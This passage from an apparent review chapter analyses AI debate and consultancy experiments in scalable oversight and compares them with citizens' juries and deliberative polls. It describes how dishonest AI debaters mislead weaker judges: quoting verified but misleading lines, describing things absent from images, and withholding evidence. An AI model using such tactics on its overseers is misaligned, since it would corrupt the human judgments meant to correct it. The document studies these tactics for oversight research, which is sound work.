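The court experiments predict that an opponent helps when the judge can tell a good rebuttal from a bad one. Suppose the judge believes any unopposed expert, and that experts are right with probability *p*. Now add an opponent who always objects. Let *g* be the chance that the judge accepts a good rebuttal, meaning one aimed at an expert who is wrong, and let *b* be the chance that she accepts a bad one, aimed at an expert who is right. Her accuracy changes from *p* to

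p(1 − b) + (1 − p)g,

so the opponent helps only if

g / b > p / (1 − p).

A purely sceptical judge accepts good and bad rebuttals equally often, so *g* equals *b*, and she benefits only if the first expert is usually wrong. A judge does not always need a scientist's understanding to tell good rebuttals from bad ones. Hans describes a trade secrets case in which complex chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, yet all but one favoured a sensible verdict, because a fair decision did not depend on the chemistry.

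How well the judge must tell good rebuttals from bad ones depends on how often the first expert is right. If the expert is right half the time, as in AI consultancy experiments, an opponent helps if the judge accepts good rebuttals even slightly more often than bad ones. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the judge must accept good rebuttals at more than nine times the rate of bad ones. The same opponent could therefore help a judge in an experiment where half the experts defend a false answer, but mislead her when the expert is usually right.

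## AI debates in which the judge sees only chosen excerpts

AI researchers first tested debate under the condition that favours it, in which experts defend false answers as often as true ones. They needed questions whose answers they knew but the judge could not work out alone, so many of them used short stories. The debaters read a story, and the judge, who has not read it, answers a question about it using their arguments and the passages they choose to quote. This is the AI experiment closest to a briefing, because all the evidence exists but the judge sees only the small part that the debaters selected.

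### Stories and verified quotations

The stories usually come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Researchers keep the hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. The stories are old science fiction, so general knowledge is little help. Each question comes with the right answer and the wrong answer that careful readers found most plausible.

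Debaters can make false claims about the story, but they cannot make up quotations without the judge noticing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used software that compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified only if it matches word for word. They told judges to trust only verified quotations. The design is somewhere between ordinary argument and economists' models of disclosure, in which a party can withhold evidence but never falsify it.

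The software checks only the wording of a quotation. If a captain in a story says early on that he has never been to Mars, and admits much later that he was lying, a debater can quote the first line, get it verified and build a false answer on it. The judge will learn of the lie only if someone quotes the admission. An opponent has a reason to quote it, but a lone consultant defending the false answer does not.

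Pictures are harder to check than text. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes debates about images in front of a "blind" judge, who has only the debaters' descriptions. It warns that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by describing things that are not in the image. If one debater falsely claims that a picture shows a dog, the opponent can deny it but has no verified excerpt to prove the claim wrong, so the judge must choose between two descriptions.

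### Debates between people

The first results came in 2022, when Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments on QuALITY with human debaters and judges, one with a single turn per debate and one with two. Neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

Michael and colleagues tried again at New York University between February and August 2023, with longer exchanges and practised debaters. Their 19 participants, including twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge began by stating how likely each answer seemed. In 91% of debates this was between 45% and 55%, so the judges started with almost no idea which answer was right. Both debaters wrote opening statements without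 seeing each other's, then the judge and the two debaters took turns until the judge decided to stop. The judge saw the debaters' latest arguments only once both were in, because liars often took longer to write and the delay would have given them away.

Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of one. The researchers also charged judges for asking for more. A judge's score was

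log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge had asked for another round. Without the charge, a patient judge could have kept going until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

The researchers collected 413 debates and consultancies, some with human experts and some with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. All the judges were human.

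| Condition | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate (154) | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy (96) | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | −1.24 |
| AI debate (87) | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy (76) | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two were equally good. Judges could be expected to reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

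The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. A judge who immediately gave each answer 50% and stopped would score −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. In the other three conditions, the penalty for extra rounds lowered the average by roughly 0.15 points. Without it, the averages would have been about −1, still no better than giving each answer 50%, although the judges were right at least 74% of the time. Overconfidence probably explains the low scores. Giving the correct answer 95% scores about −0.07, but giving the wrong answer 95% scores about −4.3. Someone who always claimed to be 95% sure and was right 74% of the time would average about −1.2 even before the penalty for extra rounds. Judges were overconfident near the top of the scale in every condition. In human debates, they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95%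 sure.

Consultants supplied more evidence than debaters. Quotations made up about 40% of what a human consultant wrote, against 27% for human debaters, and by the end the consultant had shown the judge 5.8% of the story on average. Judges of human debates saw only 3.5% but reached better verdicts. Michael and his co-authors suggest that a consultant has to quote heavily because nobody has any reason to believe the consultant's unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent fails to refute it, even without a quotation. Another explanation, compatible with theirs, is that a dishonest consultant's extra quotations all come from the misleading part of the story.

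### Where the human judges went wrong

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy in human consultancy was 74%, judges must have believed honest consultants nearly 90% of the time. GPT-4 was a much worse liar: judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a false answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the true one. Perhaps they could recognise a clumsy lie but did not fully trust a consultant even when they had not caught it lying. GPT-4's weakness at lying is probably why judges were more accurate with AI consultants than with human ones, so that result is a poor guide to how judges would do against a better liar.

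The researchers went through every wrong verdict in the human conditions and labelled the causes, often more than one per case.

| Cause | Consultancy errors | Debate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
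| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |

Missing evidence was the most common cause in both conditions. In consultancy, the person who had the evidence wanted to hide it, whereas in debate an honest expert could have produced it but did not. Michael and his co-authors therefore argue that debate's advantage should grow as experts become more skilled, because honest debaters should overlook less while dishonest consultants should get better at hiding things.

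This may be right, but the table is weak evidence for it. These accuracies imply only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition, so the 52% represents about 13 cases and the 46% about 11. Dishonest debaters would improve too, as the researchers acknowledge, and there might already be better dishonest strategies that these students had not discovered. More skilled honest debaters would also do little to help judges who miss an argument that is already clear.

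The researchers also labelled only the mistakes. They found that a quarter of debate errors followed a single round, and they recommend making judges wait for a second. Whether that would help depends on how many correct verdicts also came after one round, which the error table does not show.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The team introduced consultancy only in June and AI experts in July, and the pool of debaters changed over the months, so the conditions differed in more than format. The main result held when the researchers partly controlled for this. Judges also varied a great deal in accuracy, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them.

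Many of these judges were competitive debaters, all of them could practise by arguing the dishonest side, and they learned the right answer after every case. Members of citizens' juries lack these advantages and might do worse with the same debate.

### Debates between AI systems

GPT-4's debates had been no better than its consultancies, partly because it argued poorly. Judges complained that it was hard to get new quotations out of it, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Khan and colleagues set out to get better arguments from AI debaters. Their main method was to have one model write 16 versions of each argument and a second model, which had not seen the story, pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. The selection used no information about which answer was correct.

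Each debate and consultancy ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. The human judges were 21 paid annotators, whom the researchers chose from an initial 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. Other judges were AI models. The table shows their accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, as the expert.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
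|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% or more | 92.5% |

QuALITY reports the figure for people with the whole story, based on a slightly less strict selection of questions. If that figure is about right, human judges who had read at most 900 words of argument were nearly as accurate as people who had read everything. AI judges were much less accurate. The rows are in the same order as in the earlier example of the ten studies.

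Khan and colleagues also tried letting the judge question the debaters after each round. Kenton and colleagues report that this produced no improvement. In citizen forums, opinions seem to change most when people question experts in person, but studies of these forums could not show whether the questions made anyone more accurate.

### Making the debaters more persuasive

The experiment also tested the 2018 hypothesis that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, making both debaters more persuasive should help the honest one more. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill from four models and ran a tournament with an AI judge. They used Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their results against one another, to give each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones.

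Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges reached more accurate verdicts if the model was more persuasive. This is useful if it holds generally, because developers can measure how often a debater wins even when nobody knows the right answer.

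In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Part of this drop follows from the design, which makes it weaker evidence that a persuasive expert is dangerous without an opponent. The researchers ran every consultancy question twice, once for each answer, so a consultant who always convinces the judge brings accuracy to exactly 50%. In a debate, nothing in the design prevents the honest side from winning every time.

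The AI judge was also too trusting. In a talk about this line of work, Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, said that it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge can't do well whatever the arguments are like. Even if it believed every honest consultant, it would have to believe 80% of the dishonest ones to reach that average, and its accuracy would be

(100% + 20%) / 2 = 60%.

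The 54% in the table is therefore a low bar for debate to clear. The human judges' 78% makes for a fairer comparison.

The follow-up *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a different, better-calibrated AI judge and trained the debaters on its verdicts. According to Michael, more skilled debaters still made the judge more accurate.

### Questions with nothing hidden

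A person supervising a very capable AI system may have access to all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Hiding a story from the judge does not reproduce that situation, so Kenton and colleagues compared tasks that hid an article from the judge with tasks that hid nothing. They used nine sets of 128 questions. Three sets came with an article that only the experts could read. In the other six, the judge saw everything the experts saw. Five of those six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the last combined text with images.

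Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the experts, and four models of differing ability served as judges. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, both on tasks that hid an article from the judge and on tasks that did not. Comparing debate with the same judge answering alone is a more demanding test.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
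|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and his co-authors put most weight on the two middle judges, which were weaker than the debaters but capable enough to follow their arguments. Debate clearly helped these judges when the article was hidden from them, but helped little or not at all when they could see it. On the questions with images, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, it did about as well with debate as when answering alone, with no significant difference, but significantly worse with consultancy than with either. The opposing debater therefore seems to have prevented the harm a lone advocate would have done, without improving on the judge's own answers.

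Khan and colleagues had seen hints of this in a few tests without hidden text, although their judge was the same model as the debaters. More persuasive debaters also mattered less in the broader experiment, improving accuracy somewhat when an article was hidden and hardly at all otherwise. When the researchers generated four versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive, the debaters' ratings seemed to go up but accuracy did not.

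The weak results may be a poor guide to how well debate can work. AI judges get a lot of training in answering questions and probably very little in judging debates, which may give answering alone an unfair advantage. Kenton and his co-authors also used expert models that hadn't been trained to debate, whereas the debate proposal relies on that training. But those models had been trained to be honest, so they may have argued half-heartedly for false answers, and models more willing to lie could make debate look worse.

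### When the expert chooses the answer

These experiments assign the first expert a false answer half the time, and the previous section's formula predicts that an opponent is less useful when that expert is usually right. Kenton and colleagues provide a test by separating out the cases in which the expert had argued for the answer that the model would have chosen anyway. On tasks with a hidden article, that answer was correct 88% of the time. At that rate, by the formula, an opponent would improve accuracy only if the judge accepted good rebuttals more than about 7.3 times as often as bad ones (0.88 / 0.12).

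The judges were not very discerning. On these tasks, they were more accurate with the lone expert than with the debate because they mostly believed the expert, who was mostly right. In the debate, the opponent sometimes talked them out of a correct answer.

When the expert was wrong, judges who heard only the expert usually accepted the mistake, while judges in the debate, who also heard an opponent, caught far more mistakes. Kenton and his co-authors consider these cases more important for training, because a judge who approves a model's mistakes teaches it to repeat them. For someone who just wants an answer, the lone expert would have been the better choice. A citizens' jury would face the same trade-off when deciding whether to hear an opponent of a well-established scientific finding.

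### How much the hidden text explains

In a debate about a hidden story, the judge sees parts of the story and hears an opponent challenge the first expert. In consultancy, the judge also sees parts of the story, but there is no opponent. Comparing the two shows roughly how much of debate's benefit comes from the excerpts and how much from the opponent.

In the New York experiment, judges' accuracy was about 50% without an expert, 74% with a single human expert who lied half the time, and 84% with a debate. With AI experts and the annotators that Khan and colleagues recruited, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%. A single expert raised accuracy by about 24 points in the first experiment and 18 in the second, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10 in both. By this reckoning, about 65% to 70% of the human judges' improvement came from being told about a story they had not read.

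The other 10 points came from something about having two sides, not from seeing more text, since both experiments gave one consultant as much room as two debaters. The evidence from AI debates does not support crediting the rebuttals. Kenton and his co-authors found no significant difference between debates of three rounds and debates of one. In their standard format, neither side sees the other's argument in the first round, so the judge of a one-round debate gets two separate cases, each with its own evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also reports that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference on code and logic tasks. Human debates may be different, since the New York judges usually asked for more than one round even though they lost points for it.

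If the judge mainly needs to see evidence chosen by each side, an organiser could get much of the benefit of an opposing witness by commissioning a second written briefing from the other side, without any cross-examination. This is a conjecture from experiments with AI models, and no citizen forum appears to have tested it on questions with known answers.

Researchers were still using the hidden-story design after these results, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). The design takes few resources, has an answer key and makes the judge depend on the debate. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the judge "artificially limited" and describes the main difficulty as designing studies that imitate the gap between people and AI systems that surpass them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do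 Not* (2026) still cites the 2024 finding that debate does not consistently beat direct answering when nothing is hidden from the judge.

Others have questioned the format. In most of these experiments, the debaters argue freely. Unlike in the prime-counting example, no rule forces them to narrow the dispute to a point the judge can check. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, 2026) replaces the contest with a procedure in which the two sides work together on their disagreements. Non-expert AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with standard debate.

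Every judge that Kenton and his co-authors tested, including the weakest, did best on the hidden-article tasks when it could read the article itself and answer without help. Debate is meant for evidence too long or too difficult for the judge to read directly, unlike a story of about 5,000 words. An organiser whose jurors could read the original report in an evening should probably give it to them.

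## Judges' prior beliefs and panels of judges

The judges in the story experiments had not read the story, so they had no reason to prefer either answer at the start. People who judge wind farms, vaccines or an AI system's honesty usually have an opinion already, which affects how a briefing can influence them. An obvious remedy is to use several judges and hope that their errors cancel out.

### How a starting view filters a briefing

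Judges who start with different beliefs can give the same evidence its proper weight and still reach opposite verdicts, so a starting view is not in itself a bias. Suppose a briefing contains evidence that is four times as likely to exist if a claim is true as if it is false. By the rules of probability, each judge should multiply their odds on the claim by four. A judge who thought the claim 10% likely should then think it 31% likely, and one who started at 60% should move to 86%. Disagreement among jurors who heard the same witnesses therefore does not prove that any of them listened unfairly.

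*Confirmation bias* occurs when a person's starting view affects how they handle the evidence. They may look for evidence that agrees with them, or discount evidence that does not. If the doubter in the example treated the evidence as only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, her confidence in the claim would rise only to 18%.

In May 2020, researchers used an online mini-public on traffic in the centre of Turku, Finland, to measure which evidence people look for. The 171 participants saw eight headlines about private cars, four favourable and four critical, and said which articles they would want to read. Researchers scored each person's choices from −8 to 8, where a positive score meant a preference for articles that matched their own opinion. The average score was 1.01 before three hours of moderated small-group discussion and 1.05 afterwards. Participants' opinions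 became more critical of cars, but their preference for agreeable articles did not change. People with more extreme opinions had a stronger preference for such articles, both before and after the discussion.

Three hours online may be too short to change such a habit, and the study had no control group. The preference was also mild, since more than half of the participants scored zero or below at the start. When organisers supply both sides of the case, the preference may do little harm. It matters more when participants choose their own sources, as the Scottish jurors did when they looked for more information at home, or as a jury does when it names its own witnesses.

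### Checking an expert who is usually right

People can also strengthen an error while honestly trying to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants said how likely each answer seemed, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

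The participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Anyone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time, without the roughly 16 hours of research. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after their research, even on questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, although it rose less on those. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

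Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on whether the search would have exposed a mistake. Suppose a searcher spots the error in half of the wrong answers and never sees an error in a right one. The probability that an answer is right if it survives the search is then

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.86.

For a searcher who spots only one error in ten, it is 0.77, barely higher than before the search. Because each searcher spots some errors, average confidence in the *wrong* answers should fall from 75% to 43% for the good searcher and to 69% for the poor one. In the experiment it rose. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Participants may also simply have overestimated their chance of noticing a mistake, which requires no wish to agree with the AI. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the points on its lists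 were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An influential 2022 experiment led by Samuel Bowman had more encouraging results. People who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. This suggests that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy does better than the person or the model alone as long as each can answer questions the other can't, but once the model can answer every question the judge can, it amounts to agreeing with the model.

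Hearing both sides did not clearly solve the problem. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model arguing for its own answer.

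### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

The freelancers had a prior belief about the expert, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied prior beliefs about the subject. In that study, 34 Americans who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. The experts were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Each debate or consultancy ran for three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. The table shows judge accuracy before and after, over 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

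| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| Sceptical | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |
| All | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |

Mainstream judges finished 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while for sceptics the difference was 5 points and could have been chance. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, so the contrast comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. The researchers' statistical models could not rule out chance as the reason consultancy affected the two groups differently.

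The two groups were also about equally accurate before they heard any arguments. People's general view of the pandemic evidently does not determine how well they judge a specific claim, such as that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can help people on both sides of a controversy, but weaker evidence that it can overcome a prior belief that causes mistakes.

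In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges often gave way to a lone consultant who disagreed with them, although the researchers write that such disagreement often provokes resistance. When the consultant argued against the judge's answer, 75% of judges who had started out wrong abandoned their answer, as did 51% of those who had started out right. This gap suggests that judges could tell true claims from false ones to some extent. Among mainstream judges, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates.

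Debate was better at helping judges keep right answers than at correcting firmly held wrong ones. Of the judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, a third changed their minds after a debate and 42% did after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, with the same age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters knew whom it was playing, it was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. It agreed with the person it was imitating in 66% of debates, but two judges with roughly these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. The imitations were therefore a poor guide to what a particular person would decide. This limits what we can learn from the study's claims about climate change, which only AI judges evaluated.

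### Wrong beliefs about new technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose prior beliefs that were more relevant to the answer. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Each false statement fits a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks that reliable supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each experiment had roughly equal numbers of people who held the true general belief and people who held the false one.

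Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants, and debates had three turns of at most 100 words each. There was no hidden text. The judges had no expertise in the subject, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The five experiments involved 507 people, but the main comparison is between the 92 who read a debate and the 80 who questioned a consultant.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
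|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Consultancy changed more minds than debate, about equally in both directions, and made people more confident but not more accurate. Measuring only how far opinions moved, as most studies of citizen forums do, would have made consultancy look like the more effective briefing.

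The final accuracy is less impressive than the gain. The debate group started unusually low, below 50%, and ended at 57.6%. If all 92 people had guessed, the result would have been at least this far from 50% about one time in six. The 9-point gap in final accuracy between the debate and consultancy groups could also easily be due to chance. So there is fairly good evidence that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused, but not that it made these judges reliable.

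Judges' general beliefs had a large effect on their answers. Before the debate, 62% of judges with the right general belief and 20% of those with the wrong one chose the true statement. Afterwards, 70% and 44% did. Debate narrowed the gap from 42 points to 26, but judges who started with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right. Consultancy left the gap almost unchanged, at about 23 points before and 24 after.

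Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. They had been right on 50.6% of the original questions and were right on 58.4% of the new ones. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carries over to related questions, partly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main debate experiment. But the 58.4% was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction), and the difference between the two experiments had a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the benefit may carry over in full, in part or not at all.

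The answer key is a further weakness, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no experts in the subjects checked them. One statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A well-informed judge might dispute that, depending on what counts as an organ.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2, given no instructions about what to believe, improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew most of the answers already, so debates could lower their accuracy more than raise it.

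The researchers then told the AI judges to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when that belief was right and fell from 13% to 8% when it was wrong. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% when the assigned belief was wrong. The researchers had told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons to, so these figures may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict, and they are not a good model of a person who sincerely believes something false.

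### When voting removes errors

If one judge is unreliable, a panel might do better. The mathematics of jury votes goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, whom *When consensus acquits* credits with showing in 1785 that the best rule is to convict once enough jurors favour it. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. A majority of three judges is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

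0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

Seven such judges would reach 71%, and 101 would reach 98%. The mistakes scatter, while the right answers pile up on the same side.

Now suppose every judge reads the same briefing. 70% of the time it is sound, and each judge has a 75% chance of being right. The other 30% of the time it is misleading, perhaps because it omits a decisive fact, and each judge has only a 25% chance. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), so individual accuracy is unchanged, but the panels behave very differently.

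| Judges on the panel | Independent errors | One shared briefing | One shared briefing, when it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 16% |
| 7 | 71% | 67% | 7% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% | under 1% |

When all the judges read the same briefing, no panel can be right more than 70% of the time, which is how often the briefing is sound. Voting evens out differences between the judges, but not an error they all take from the briefing. When the briefing misleads, adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely, because the few who see through it are less likely to form a majority. A misled panel's vote would also look as convincing as a well-briefed panel's. In a large panel, about 75% would vote for the right answer after a sound briefing, and about 75% for the wrong one after a misleading briefing.

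A natural response is to give different members different briefings. If there are two booklets, and each misleads 30% of the time independently of the other, a large panel split evenly between them is still right only 70% of the time. Both booklets are sound in 49% of cases and both mislead in 9%. In the remaining 42%, the two halves' votes cancel out, and the majority is right half the time by luck. But splitting the panel lets the organisers see whether the halves agree. When they do, the verdict is right 84% of the time (0.49 / 0.58). When they do not, at least one booklet must be misleading. Three independent booklets would raise the panel's accuracy to 78%. The improvement will be smaller if the booklets draw on the same experts, because they will tend to share omissions.

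A shared prior belief has the same effect as a shared briefing. A panel of any size may keep a misconception that most of its members start with.

### Votes among people and among AI models

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The members never met. The researchers calculated how each group would have voted before and after the debate, first counting every vote equally and then giving more weight to confident judges. Accuracy improved significantly under both methods. Simple majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighted votes went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy human judges reached in any of the experiments.

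Most of that gain came from the debate, since the votes before it used the same method. Individual judges in the debate and human-discussion experiments were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so voting seems to have added only a few points. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 66% of the time. Weighted voting was right for two more groups out of 72 than simple voting. Confidence did carry some information, though, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

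Judges' starting beliefs still affected their votes. In the 36 groups where most members started with the right general belief, weighted votes were right 86% of the time after the debate. In the other 36, where most members shared a misconception, debate raised accuracy from 19% to 44%.

In a separate experiment, judges discussed the debate in online chat rooms of two to four people for 3 to 10 minutes. This did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The accuracy of people who instead discussed the question with two AI models rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could be due to chance.

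The problem of shared errors is easy to see in AI panels, because a developer can fill every seat with a copy of the same model. In Carro and colleagues' uniform panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. A bare majority had instructions to hold one general belief, and the rest to hold the other. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, whether they voted or deliberated.

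When judges in three-member uniform panels discussed the question without having to agree, those in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and those in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The drop came mainly from panels where most judges had started with the right belief and the mistaken minority sometimes won them over.

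Judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than to adopt one. Across the uniform panels of three, those with the right general belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while those with the wrong belief adopted it 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive than true ones when the two sides are otherwise equal, which would count against the hypothesis behind AI debate. The evidence for this is thin. In their most direct test, which accounted for the judges' confidence, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.22). The researchers also acknowledge that the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more stubbornly.

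The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which mixed five models and gave each judge a different background. Mistaken minorities gave way more often than correct ones, 28% against 11% in panels of seven, and discussion raised those panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of using different models from that of the invented backgrounds. It also did not test voting in diverse panels, where the mathematics predicts the largest benefit.

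Using different models does not guarantee different errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries from a set of five small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%. The leading models shared most of their mistakes, so running three models instead of one improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. Choosing models with different weaknesses might work better, but it would require knowing which questions each one gets wrong.

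### Convergence, polarisation and domination in citizen forums

Social pressure could have a similar effect on people. Critics of citizen deliberation have long argued that discussion distorts opinions in predictable ways. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues tested three such claims on data from 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

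- *Convergence* means that opinions within a group become more alike. People may play down disagreements to get along.
- *Polarisation* means that the group's average moves further towards the extreme it already leaned to. If most members lean one way, most of the arguments and most of the approval are likely to favour that side.
- *Domination* means that the group's average moves towards the initial opinion of its socially advantaged members, defined here as men, the better educated and the better off.

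If discussion had no systematic tendency of this kind, each would occur in about half of the cases. Convergence occurred in 59.5% and polarisation in 45.4%, so groups moved towards the middle more often than towards an extreme. Domination occurred in 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the type of advantage. People did change their minds, but not in the ways the critics predicted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical participant moved by 0.2 in one direction or the other, but the average effects were tiny, and the spread of opinion within groups fell by 0.013.

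Luskin and colleagues attribute this to the design of deliberative polls. Participants do not have to reach a decision, moderators discourage shows of hands, and organisers assign people to groups at random, so most groups contain a range of opinions. This explanation is plausible and fits the results from AI panels that had to reach a consensus, but the researchers acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on which features matter. The reassuring figures may not apply to citizens' juries, which have to produce a shared conclusion. Jury organisers could at least ask jurors to vote privately before the discussion, to show whether a minority later gave way.

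The three measures cannot detect an error that comes from the briefing. Suppose a misleading booklet moves every participant up the scale by 0.1. A group that starts at 0.4 ends in the middle, which counts as the opposite of polarisation, while a group that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.7, which counts as polarisation. The spread within each group stays the same. Averaged over many groups, the booklet's effect could disappear from all three measures. Luskin and colleagues read the small averages as a sign that participants were weighing the merits of each policy, but the averages are equally compatible with participants carefully weighing a one-sided set of merits.

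### Juries as a remedy for systematic error

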